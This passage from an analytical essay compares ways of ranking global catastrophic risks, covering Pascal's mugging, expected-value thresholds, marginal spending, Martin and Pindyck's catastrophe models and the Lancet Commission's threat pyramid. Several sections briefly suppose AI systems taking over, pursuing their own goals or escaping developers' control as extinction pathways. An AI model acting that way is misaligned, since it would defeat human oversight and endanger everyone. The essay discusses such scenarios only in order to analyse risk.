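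A stricter rule could ignore small changes too, by always preferring a definite improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever is at stake. Tarsney proves that any such rule leads in a circle. Take someone for whom one more life saved for certain always outweighs a 1% shift in probability. They start with a policy that saves 101 lives, then accept a series of changes. Each one saves an extra life whatever happens, but also costs 101 lives if a hundred-sided die shows a particular number. These are the lives saved:

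| | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 | Die shows 3 | Die shows 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 103 | 103 |
| After 100 changes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

They think each change is an improvement, but they end up saving 100 lives for certain instead of 101. With a threshold of one in a quadrillion, the circle takes at least a quadrillion steps, so nobody would complete it. The repeated small risks in the ruin argument add up in the same way.

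Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should therefore reject any requirement to be either fanatical or anti-fanatical. They can have no preference between some safe bets and some long shots, as long as they let their earlier choices guide later ones so that they don't choose in circles. This position is coherent, but it leaves gaps in a ranking where extinction risks and certain deaths are hardest to compare.

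### Ignoring the outlandish

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that people may ignore outcomes that happen only under accounts of the world they hardly believe at all, but not outcomes that are merely improbable. A shifty man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic deserves no attention. But suppose a warlord will take someone's pocket change and, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now, release medicine for millions of children. Most people would pay, even if the snow were as improbable as the magic. Snow in Los Angeles fits what we know about the world, while magic would overturn it.

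This rule explains the two reactions better than a threshold does, and it keeps asteroid impacts in a ranking, however rare, because they need no new physics. But "hardly believe" is itself a matter of probability, so the rule still uses a threshold, applied to theories about the world instead of events. For AI, the question becomes whether the theory behind the danger is outlandish. The rule lets people ignore the danger if they find the idea of an AI taking over the world as strange as magic, but not if they think it a plausible result of current research.

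### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) replaces expected value with *stochastic dominance*, the level-by-level comparison that can still rank some risks with infinite expectations. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. By itself, this rule cannot rank saving one life for certain against a long shot at saving a billion. The certain option has a better chance of saving at least one life, but the long shot has a better chance of saving a billion, so neither dominates.

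The comparison changes once the total includes everything else of value in the world, because nobody knows how much that is. Suppose the uncertainty about this total spans about a billion lives. Saving one more life then raises the chance of reaching any particular total by roughly one in a billion at most. A long shot with a one-in-a-million chance of a vast benefit raises it by up to one in a million. If very high and very low totals are not too improbable, the long shot can give the better chance of reaching every total. If the long shot's chance of success is below about one in a billion, it doesn't, and people are free to refuse it.

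This result is attractive because it supports ordinary expected-value reasoning without obliging Pascal to pay the mugger. But it makes the boundary depend on facts such as how many animals have ever lived and how happy they were. It also works only for someone who values all lives equally, wherever and whenever they occur, and a government ranking hazards for its own citizens may not do so.

### The chance of a disaster and the chance of preventing it

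The charge that all work on extinction risks is Pascal's mugging, which critics sometimes make, mostly fails when applied to the chance of the disaster itself. Estimates for extinction from AI run from about 0.4% to 10% or more. The 0.4% comes from superforecasters, and it would have to be nearly 4,000 times too high for the true chance to be below one in a million. Even their median for natural pathogens, the lowest in the 2022 tournament, was about one in 55,000.

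People routinely act on probabilities smaller than the estimates for AI risk. An airliner's engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet airliners can fly on the other engine and pilots practise for the emergency. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to cause mass extinction, although the chance of an impact is about one in a million per century. These precautions are not regarded as examples of Pascal's mugging. The comparison is imperfect, because records of engine failures and craters support those probabilities, whereas the AI estimates rest on judgement. That makes the AI estimates uncertain, but it does not make them very small.

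Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, rejects it as a reason to work on extinction risks. He thinks that if one danger has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future, there should be another danger to work on instead that has a much larger chance. He also thinks AI is dangerous enough that the case for working on it doesn't depend on such an argument.

The chance that one person's money or effort prevents a disaster is different from the chance that the disaster happens. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses a new institute through which mathematicians would work on AI safety. He reasons that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million". This counts only people alive now, so it doesn't rely on astronomical numbers of future lives.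 However, it requires the probability to fall by 0.1 percentage points. Cutting a 3% risk by a thousandth of its value would instead save about 250,000 expected lives. Both calculations assume the reduction. Gowers gives no evidence that mathematicians could achieve it, and reports that the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, expects an international treaty to slow AI development to do far more.

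If a thousand mathematicians contributed equally to the full reduction, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, worth about 8,000 expected lives. With a million donors instead, each would have a one-in-a-billion chance, worth about eight expected lives. Ignoring probabilities below one in a million would mean counting each donation as worthless, even though together the donations would save about eight million expected lives. This is the slicing problem again, with the reduction divided among people instead of causes or days, and it also applies to voters in a large election.

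Yudkowsky's answer is to judge the whole effort first. Each contributor to a large project has a small chance of being decisive, which is no objection if the project itself has a reasonable chance of success. Contributing would be Pascalian only if the whole effort were very unlikely to lead to a good outcome. For AI safety, that depends on whether the research or regulation works, and a high estimate of the danger doesn't show that either will.

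Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows what happens without that check. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a plague that will end humanity. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish a vaccine in time. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes the combined chance one in a quadrillion. But if humanity survives, ten quadrillion people could still be born, so buying the stranger a pint would save ten lives in expectation.

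| Action | Chance of preventing extinction | Lives counted | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the mathematicians' work | 0.1% | 8.2 billion alive now | 8.2 million |
| One of 1,000 equal contributors | 1 in a million | 8.2 billion alive now | 8,200 |
| The pint | 1 in a quadrillion | 10 quadrillion in the future | 10 |

Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early anyway. Even if the chance of that is 99%, the expected benefit is still a tenth of a life, which is a great deal for £2. The stranger points out that every action has some chance of affecting humanity's survival. Driving to one shop might cause a collision with a diplomat on the way to a peace treaty. Driving to the other might support a brand whose orange packaging makes some future leader slightly more aggressive. Unless the two chances are exactly equal, the difference between them matters more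 than the price and quality of the groceries.

Pascal has no evidence about which shop is safer, and he made up his figures for the plague. If the true chance were one in 10<sup>20</sup>, the pint would save a ten-thousandth of a life in expectation, and he has no way to tell which figure is closer. An expected-value maximiser can still refuse the pint without ignoring small probabilities, because giving the £2 to an established vaccine programme has a better-supported chance of preventing a plague. He would still have to give away the £2.

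## From a ranking of risks to a choice of actions

A government deciding which risks to spend money on needs to know how much harm the money can prevent. Even a perfect ranking of risks is not enough for this decision, because it describes only how much harm each hazard threatens to do.

### What the next billion buys

Economists call the effect of a little more spending its *marginal* effect. For a programme that saves lives, this is the hazard's expected death toll multiplied by the share of it that the extra money removes. Suppose the next $1 billion would have these effects on the four invented risks:

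| Risk | Expected deaths | Share removed by $1 billion | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 million | 0.1% | 150,000 |
| B | 60 million | 0.5% | 300,000 |
| C | 40 million | 1% | 400,000 |
| D | 8 million | 2% | 160,000 |

The money does the most good against C, which ranks third by expected deaths and second by largest possible toll. A ranks first by expected deaths but is the worst place to spend this billion, perhaps because governments already spend heavily on it and have used up the cheap measures. Ranking the risks by expected harm gives the right order for spending only if a dollar removes the same share of each risk.

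The best target also changes as spending increases. If each further billion spent on a risk prevents half as many deaths as the one before, the best way to spend $4 billion is $2 billion on C and $1 billion each on B and D. That prevents 1.06 million expected deaths, compared with 750,000 if all the money goes to C.

Someone who cares only about extinction should likewise compare how much each action lowers the probability of extinction. The size of each risk still matters a great deal when risks differ enormously. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 200 times their median for natural pathogens. By those estimates, a dollar spent on natural pathogens would have to remove about 200 times as large a share of the risk as a dollar spent on AI to do as much good.

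But even a risk as small as an asteroid impact can be worth reducing. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a 2007 analysis in which Matheny found that halving the chance of an extinction-level impact this century would be worth far more than it would cost.

Some actions make a disaster less severe without making it less likely. Plans to share food after a nuclear war would leave the chance of war unchanged, but the famine simulation suggests that sharing could save billions of lives. A ranking with one number per hazard doesn't show whether it would be cheaper to reduce the hazard's likelihood or its severity.

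### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Governments usually judge projects separately and approve those whose benefits exceed their costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that this approach can fail when the projects are large compared with the economy.

In their model, several kinds of catastrophe strike at random, possibly more than once, and each strike destroys part of the world's consumption. The benefit of eliminating one kind is *w*, the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost is *t*, the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for eliminating it. The usual rule is to eliminate every kind for which *w* is greater than *t*.

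Martin and Pindyck measure welfare with the same formula as Weitzman, with relative risk aversion *η* above 1, and convert both shares into changes in welfare:

*B* = (1 − *w*)<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1 and *K* = (1 − *t*)<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1.

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Doing nothing scores 1. Benefits add up, but costs multiply because each new tax falls on people whom earlier taxes have made poorer.

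Take two identical catastrophes with *w* = 40%, *t* = 35% and *η* = 2. For each, *B* is 1/0.6 − 1, or 0.667, and *K* is 1/0.65 − 1, or 0.538. The scores are:

- averting neither: 1
- averting one: 1.667 ÷ 1.538 = 1.083
- averting both: 2.333 ÷ 1.538<sup>2</sup> = 0.986

Society should avert either one of the two risks and accept the other. Averting both is worse than doing nothing, even though each project passes the usual test, because the two taxes would take 58% of society's consumption and it would give up at most 57% to be rid of both risks.

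The exact order depends on the model. Martin and Pindyck also give a simpler example with the same values of *w*, *t* and *η*, in which two catastrophes are certain to happen on a known date and each halves consumption. In this example, averting both is better than averting neither, but averting only one is still best.

Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also fail. In another of their examples, the largest catastrophe has *w* = 50% and *t* = 33%, and two smaller ones each have *w* = 37.5% and *t* = 20%. With *η* = 2, the scores are:

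| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| One of the smaller ones | 1.28 |
| The largest | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The largest and one smaller one | 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one catastrophe should choose the largest. But if it starts with that one and adds projects for as long as they help, it stops at 1.39 and misses the best choice, which does not avert the largest catastrophe.

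Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real hazards, using what they stress are very rough numbers:

| Hazard | Cost (*t*) | *w* if *η* = 2 | Avert? | *w* if *η* = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
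| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven risks pass the usual test at both levels of risk aversion, but the rule never recommends averting them all. At the higher level, it adds the climate catastrophe to the set worth averting and drops bioterrorism and storms. In the model, the climate catastrophe has only a 0.4% chance of happening each year but would destroy 20% of consumption on average, and a more risk-averse society gives more weight to rare, severe losses. The list omits AI and war between nuclear powers, so it can't be used to rank the four risks that people compare most often.

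The benefit of averting one hazard also depends on the others. *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) estimates that, with *η* = 4, society would give up 14.5% of consumption to eliminate major pandemics if they were the only danger. The figure rises to 30.9% when six other hazards are present, because those hazards may leave people poorer and less able to bear a further loss. The amounts society would give up to eliminate each of the seven hazards add up to about 30% of consumption if each is calculated in isolation, and 91% if each is calculated with the others present. Eliminating all seven is worth 44%, so adding up separate studies can understate or overstate the total benefit.

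This result matters less when the spending is small. If we divide the shares in the example of two identical catastrophes by 100, so that *w* is 0.4% and *t* is 0.35%, averting both becomes the best choice. Most proposals for vaccine research or AI safety would cost far less than 1% of the world's consumption, so the result gives little reason to fund one and neglect the other. It matters more for very expensive measures, such as stopping a major technology altogether, and for long lists of cheaper ones. If *η* = 2 and many independent catastrophes each have *w* = 2% and *t* = 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them.

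The advice to leave one of two identical catastrophes alone also assumes that society must avert a catastrophe completely or not at all. Martin and Pindyck extend the model to partial reductions. Under their simplest assumption about cost, two successive reductions cost the same as one reduction of their combined size. The best policy in the example is then to remove either 82% of one catastrophe's probability or 41% of each, and both options score 1.086. A government could therefore treat the two catastrophes alike, as long as it limits its total spending.

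### Catastrophes that kill

The 2015 model describes every catastrophe as a loss of consumption, which suits a financial crisis better than a plague. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, added deaths by treating each death as a very large fall in the victim's consumption. They set the size of the fall using the value of a statistical life, which they took to be seven times lifetime consumption. With *η* = 2, a death is equivalent to an 87.5% fall, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people does as much harm as cutting everyone's consumption by 26%.

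They compared a pandemic of that severity, which has a 2% chance of happening each year, with nuclear terrorism, which has a 4% chance and lowers consumption by about 5.5%. At *η* = 2, society would give up 27% of consumption to eliminate the pandemics, 15% to eliminate the terrorism and 36% to eliminate both. If eliminating each one costs 5% of consumption, society should eliminate both. But with *η* = 4 and a life valued at only three times lifetime consumption, it should eliminate only the terrorism. With *η* = 4, the original value of life and a population that doesn't grow, it should eliminate only the pandemics.

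The formula with *B* and *K* does not hold when catastrophes kill people, because deaths divide the population into two groups with different levels of consumption. The analyst instead has to calculate welfare for each combination of projects. The extension also contains a judgement about future people. It measures deaths as the gap between the actual population and the population without catastrophes, so when the population is growing, the descendants the dead would have had also count as deaths.

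Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, later estimated that eliminating major pandemics would be worth about 10% of consumption if they strike every 50 years on average, and about 18% if they strike every 25. Between a third and two fifths of those figures comes from the risk of severe recessions. The value of a statistical life is based on choices about small risks, so it suits a pandemic that kills one person in 25 but is a much weaker guide to a disaster that kills most of humanity.

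### Shared causes and shared remedies

These models assume that catastrophes occur independently, but the four global risks are connected. AI could help someone design a pathogen or plan its release, and it could also make nuclear war more likely. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley mention the possibility that most nuclear risk lies in future technologies that make countries doubt they could retaliate after an attack, and so tempt them to strike first. AI that could locate hidden missiles and submarines might have that effect.

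When hazards overlap, separate estimates can count the same disaster twice. Suppose one team estimates a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and another estimates a 2.5% chance of an engineered pandemic. If both figures include a 1% chance that someone uses AI to design the pathogen, the combined chance is about 4.5%, not 5.5%. The ranking then depends on how the shared cases are classified. AI leads by 3% to 1.5% if they count only as AI disasters, but pandemics lead by 2.5% to 2% if they count only as pandemics.

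Estimating each hazard separately can also leave out combinations of disasters. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites scenarios in which several disasters together end humanity, although none of them could do so alone. It also notes that most economic models still treat hazards as independent.

Overlap matters most for choosing remedies. Suppose a reserve of food and medical supplies lowers the expected tolls of B, C and D by 1% each, preventing 600,000, 400,000 and 80,000 expected deaths, or 1.08 million in total. A programme that costs the same and lowers A's toll by 0.5% would prevent 750,000. The reserve is the better choice, but a government that gave each hazard its own budget might never consider it, because the reserve would prevent fewer deaths from any one hazard than the programme would prevent from A.

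Martin and Pindyck handle a shared remedy by treating the hazards it prevents as a single catastrophe. In the example of two identical catastrophes, a policy that eliminated both for a single 35% tax would score 2.333 ÷ 1.538, or 1.52, which is far better than averting one of them for the same tax.

A remedy for one hazard can also make another worse. Slowing AI development might reduce the danger from AI but delay new vaccines. The government then has to add up the policy's good and bad effects across all hazards.

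### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. Their argument relies only on the method that governments already use for road safety, which compares the cost of a measure with the value of the lives it saves. The argument does not depend on a worst-case rule or on infinite losses like those in the dismal theorem.

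They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next century, they take Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%.

That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. With a world population of up to nine billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five ninths of that figure. After allowing for people who die of other causes first, Shulman and Thornley put an American's risk at about 1% over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

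A rough calculation shows what this implies for spending. Five ninths of some 340 million Americans is 189 million people, so lowering the probability of a catastrophe by one in 10,000 would prevent about 19,000 expected American deaths. At $9 million per death, roughly the value that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, this is worth $170 billion, not counting the benefit to other countries. A ten-year programme would need to remove only one part in 185 of the estimated risk to achieve it. Spending $170 billion would take less than 0.1% of American output over the decade, so Martin and Pindyck's result is no reason to reject it. Since a government would fund the whole programme, the tiny chance that one donor makes the difference is not an issue.

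Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not base policy on an argument from the value of future generations. They say this argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They would also fund things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover, but only as far as the present public is willing to pay. They expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations great weight. That is plausible if the cheap measures remove most of the risk that money can remove, but the two policies would reduce risk by very different amounts if expensive measures could remove much more.

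All three probabilities come from one philosopher, and the largest, for AI, is the most speculative. Ord's 10% is also the chance of an *existential* catastrophe, which could include a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, so counting all of it as at least five billion deaths may overstate the toll. Shulman and Thornley point out the opposite error for engineered pandemics, since Ord's 3% leaves out any that kill billions but from which humanity recovers.

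The nuclear figure assumes that a full-scale war would kill at least five billion people. In the famine simulation, only the largest war left that many without food, and the National Academies thought countries would probably fire about half their weapons. Shulman expects a less severe famine than the studies his paper cites, and the paper's own estimate for nuclear war is about 3%, not 5%. Spreading the risk evenly over the century overstates the next decade's share if the most dangerous technology arrives later, and understates it if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace.

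These objections weaken the argument less than they would weaken a ranking. Leaving out nuclear war lowers the risk per decade from 1.85% to 1.35%, and leaving out AI instead lowers it to 0.8%. Even if every probability were ten times too high, a programme that removed 1/185 of the risk would still be worth about $17 billion to Americans.

The share of the risk that a programme removes is the harder input to defend. Shulman and Thornley's proposals include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, and safer laboratories. Each could plausibly help, but nobody can observe how much it changes the probability of an event that has never happened. Ambiguity about whether an intervention works affects the result as directly as ambiguity about the risk. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a review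 of decades of studies that found a median benefit of about four dollars for each dollar spent on reducing the risk of ordinary disasters. That record is encouraging, but engineers can learn which defences work from repeated floods, and there is no such feedback for extinction.

That study also estimates the global benefits of halving all the extinction risks that people cause or contribute to over the next hundred years. The estimated benefits are large and change little whether the study counts the next 10,000 years or the next 1.6 million, but they depend on a discount rate close to zero. The model doesn't give sensible results under ordinary assumptions, since discount rates above 0.0001% a year produced negative benefits in some cases and economic growth above 0.01% a year made the benefits infinite. Shulman and Thornley's approach is more useful to a finance ministry because it counts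 only people alive now.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* reports a 2025 estimate by Graham and colleagues that Australia faces losses of about US$4.45 billion from pandemics and US$3.58 billion from nuclear war, but it doesn't give the period. The pandemic figure is about a quarter higher. The next dollar would still be better spent on reducing the risk of nuclear war if the percentage reduction in that risk were 1.25 times what the same dollar could achieve for pandemics, and we can't tell that from estimates of losses alone.

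## Published rankings examined

A chart of global threats rarely displays the choices that produced it. Four questions help to uncover them:

- What unit measures the harm?
- Where do the figures for the tail come from?
- What number or test determines each hazard's place?
- Which decision should the ranking guide?

Four prominent assessments give widely different answers. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which the medical journal set up in 2022, reported in October 2026. Willis, Narayanan, Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the US government. The British government published a new edition of its National Risk Register in 2025. Toby Ord ranked risks by their probability of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice*.

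| Assessment | Unit of harm | Source for the tail | What determines the order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Commission | Healthy life-years lost by 2100 | Scenarios, plus forecasts for AI and nuclear war | Possible extinction for two threats, avoidable life-years for the rest | Priorities for health policy and investment |
| RAND | Several, including deaths and social instability | Published research | No single score | Federal planning for catastrophes |
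| UK register | Deaths, costs and other damage, in five bands | Mostly one scenario per risk | Bands of likelihood and impact | Emergency preparation |
| Ord | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | Ord's own judgement of the evidence | Probability of existential catastrophe | Where to direct effort on behalf of the long-term future |

### Two measures in one pyramid

The Lancet Commission's co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The Commission arranged 17 threats in a pyramid. The top tier holds malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine, the two threats with "extinction potential" before 2100. The tier below holds the other 15, each of which causes the loss of more than a billion disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs),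 or about as many as two Covid-19 pandemics.

The programme page for the report's launch, World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, defines a common measure for all the threats. It is the number of "amenable" DALYs between 2025 and 2100, meaning those that policy could prevent:

DALYs in a plausible worst future − DALYs in a plausible best future.

The Commission did calculate this for its top two threats as well. These are the figures in Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026):

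| Threat | Tier | Avoidable DALYs by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Second | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | Second | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | Second | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | Top | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear war | Top | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | Second | 1.89 billion |

The pyramid therefore combines two measures. Dockrill reports that obesity, education and inequality have the largest figures in the second tier, so if life-years decided the whole order, AI could rank no higher than fourth and nuclear war no higher than fifth. AI and nuclear war are at the top because they pass a separate test of whether a threat could end humanity this century.

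Such a picture is easy to misread. An article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 is titled *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), meaning "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity". The forecasts behind the report do give AI a higher chance of causing extinction than nuclear weapons, but the life-years cannot establish this because they measure expected health loss, including losses from disasters that most people survive. The title of Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) mentions only one of the 17 threats and does not indicate that the Commission considers the probability low.

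Kanem defended the mixture at the launch, saying that the Commission's definition of a threat was "deliberately inclusive" because it covered the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. According to 凤凰网, the Commission designed its measure to show where action would have the most leverage, not which outcome would be the most tragic. This is a good reason to compare obesity with nuclear war, but it doesn't explain the top tier, which isn't ordered by leverage. The better defence of that tier is that extinction would also prevent every generation after 2100, a loss not counted in the life-years. A separate list of possible causes of extinction would convey this without implying that they outrank obesity on the measure that the other threats share.

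### What the figures for AI and nuclear war contain

For nuclear war, the 9.35 billion DALYs come with 133 million deaths. This is an expected toll, meaning the Commission weighted the harm by its probability. Most of the futures behind that average have no nuclear war, but in some of the others billions of people die. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a range of outcomes from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Commission also forecasts 81 million deaths from conventional wars by 2100. Conventional war is in the second tier, although its toll is far more predictable than that of nuclear war.

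The figure of 133 million expected deaths is consistent with the 2022 forecasting tournament that the Commission drew on. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, and nuclear experts put it at 8%. The 4% estimate gives about 133 million expected deaths if such a catastrophe would kill 3.3 billion people on average, and the 8% estimate does if it would kill 1.7 billion. Both averages are within the range of the famine simulations.

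Extinction may account for very little of the 133 million expected deaths from nuclear war. It accounts for about 6 million if its probability is 0.074%, as the superforecasters estimated, and 44 million, a third of the total, if its probability is 0.55%, as the experts estimated. Nuclear war is therefore in the top tier because of an outcome that probably contributes less than half of its expected deaths.

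The AI figure is harder to interpret. According to Anderson, the Commission's report cites a 0.4% chance of extinction from superforecasters and a 3% chance from AI specialists. A rough calculation shows what those percentages would mean in life-years. Suppose extinction cost 8 billion people 40 healthy years each, or 320 billion in total. That is more than the 246 billion DALYs that the Commission's baseline forecast gives for all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. The expected loss depends on the probability as follows:

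| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected healthy life-years lost |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 1.3 billion |
| 3% (AI specialists) | 9.6 billion |
| 7.2% | 23.1 billion, level with obesity |
| 10% | 32 billion |

The Commission's 10.4 billion is close to the specialists' result but much larger than the superforecasters' estimates would support. Adding the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe short of extinction, counted at the minimum toll of 800 million deaths, raises their total only from 1.3 to about 1.8 billion, slightly below the figure for climate change. Whether AI ranks fourth or last by life-years among the six threats in the earlier table therefore depends mainly on which group of forecasters a reader trusts. The tournament's results so far give no reason to prefer either group.

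The figure of 40 years lost per person is also an assumption. The Commission's nuclear figures imply about 70 DALYs per death, perhaps because the Commission included illness among survivors or measured each death against a very long reference lifespan. At 70 years per person, extinction would mean a loss of 560 billion DALYs, and AI's expected burden would equal obesity's at an extinction probability of 4.1% instead of 7.2%.

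Probabilities above either threshold are easy to find. Ord's estimate for AI is 10%, although some of the catastrophes he counts as existential would leave people alive. Evan Hubinger's personal estimate exceeds 10% within a decade. A reader who accepts either figure should rank AI first even on the Commission's measure, without giving special weight to the worst case.

Counting future generations would have a similar effect. Suppose each future century would hold six billion lives of 70 healthy years, or 420 billion life-years. AI then ranks above obesity if extinction would cut off slightly more than one century of such lives at a 3% probability, or 13 centuries at 0.4%. Anyone who expects humanity to last that long and counts future lives equally would rank AI above obesity on either forecast. They would also have to count the effects of obesity and education on later generations, but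 these are probably much smaller than the loss of all those generations.

Percentages for different thresholds are easy to mix up. Cribb gives a collective estimate of 10% for extinction, which conflicts with the figures Anderson reports and is much closer to the tournament experts' 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity. In this calculation, whether AI ranks above obesity depends on whether 3% or 10% is used.

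The label "malicious AI" is also ambiguous. 凤凰网 describes biological weapons as the only route to extinction that the Commission considered, but Cribb quotes a passage in which "the final pathway is loss of control", with AI systems pursuing their own goals. The tournament's question covered any extinction caused by AI, so its percentages include accidents and loss of control as well as misuse. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop a terrorist using a chatbot but do little against a system that escapes its developers' control, so a government needs to know how much of the 10.4 billion comes from each.

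### How obesity came first

Obesity's figure of 23.1 billion DALYs is the difference between two possible futures, neither of which is a forecast. If the most likely future lies halfway between them, moving from there to the best future would save about 11.6 billion DALYs, only slightly more than the figure for AI. The same assumption would reduce education's figure to about 8 billion, below both AI and nuclear war. The figures for AI and nuclear war already include the probability that the disaster happens, so a fair comparison would require a probability for obesity's worst future too.

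The choice of scenarios affects this ranking as much as the choice of cut-off affects a tail mean. Accepting more extreme futures as "plausible" would widen every gap, some more than others. For climate change, the Commission compared warming of 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C, so its worst future excludes the warming of six degrees or more that dominated the economists' debate about fat tails. Europa Press adds that the 1.89 billion covers direct damage that researchers can measure now, and leaves out drought, displacement and effects on mental health. Much of the harm from warming would also come after 2100. Climate change's low figure is therefore weak evidence that it matters less than obesity or inequality.

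How risks are grouped also affects their order. The Commission counts high body weight, poor diet and low physical activity together as obesity, but lists smoking, alcohol and high blood pressure separately. Splitting obesity into its three parts could place each of them lower on the list than obesity is now, without changing anyone's health. Pandemics, by contrast, are already split, since the second tier includes only natural ones and part of the danger from engineered pathogens appears under AI. Adding the 17 figures together would count much of the harm more than once, because the same illness can have several causes. Dockrill reports that the Commission warns against doing this.

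The measure also gives odd results when a policy changes how many people are born. Better education reduces the total burden partly by improving health and partly by slowing population growth. People who are never born never fall ill, so slower growth counts as a gain, just as a cure does. Applied consistently, this reasoning would also count all the later illness prevented by extinction as a gain. The baseline burden averages about 3.3 billion DALYs a year, so extinction in 2050 would remove some 164 billion DALYs by 2100, equal to about half of the 320 billion life-years lost. Nobody defends that conclusion, which shows that DALYs work well for comparing treatments in a given population but need an added judgement about future people before they can measure the loss of everyone.

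None of the figures includes the cost of moving from the worst future to the best. Murray accurately described the estimates as showing "how much health loss could be avoided in each area", but a finance minister would also need to know the cost of avoiding it.

### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and mirror life

The Commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes out of the pyramid because it judged both too improbable before 2100, although it accepted that in theory they could cause human extinction. A threat therefore needs more than a negligible chance of causing extinction to be in the top tier, so the tier is not a pure worst-case ranking.

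Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million for asteroids and comets and one in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war was about one in 1,350. If the Commission had similar probabilities in mind, its cut-off lies between one in 10,000 and one in 1,350. That range is narrow, given that nuclear war tops the chart and supervolcanoes are missing from it. The exclusion makes sense in expected life-years, because if extinction means a loss of 320 billion life-years, a one-in-10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of 32 million, far below the billion that the second tier requires.

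Anderson quotes Kanem as applying that billion to the total burden in the Commission's reference forecast, while Dockrill describes a billion *avoidable* DALYs. A common disease that nobody knew how to prevent would qualify under the first description but not the second.

Mirror life is missing because the Commission thought it was too early to estimate the danger. The term refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nobody has made one. Astronomers can estimate a probability for asteroids, and it is very small, but no such estimate exists for mirror life. Leaving it out of a chart of extinction threats treats its probability as zero, a mistake that worst-case thinking is supposed to prevent. The Commission could have listed it separately as a threat it could not yet rank.

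Advanced AI also has no historical record, so it is treated differently from mirror life partly because forecasts exist for AI and not for mirror life. Attention may also have contributed. When the Commission began, IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and drug-resistant infections, along with any other prominent threats that might emerge. AI was not among the examples, but four years later it was at the top. The Commission has called for a rolling yearly review, according to *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview summary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This is a reasonable remedy for such omissions, since mirror life could be added once evidence accumulates.

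The end date of 2100 also excludes some possibilities. Cribb describes climate change as a third extinction threat whose danger lies in later centuries. A chart that ran to 2300 might have three threats in its top tier, even if the science were the same.

### RAND's assessment without a ranking

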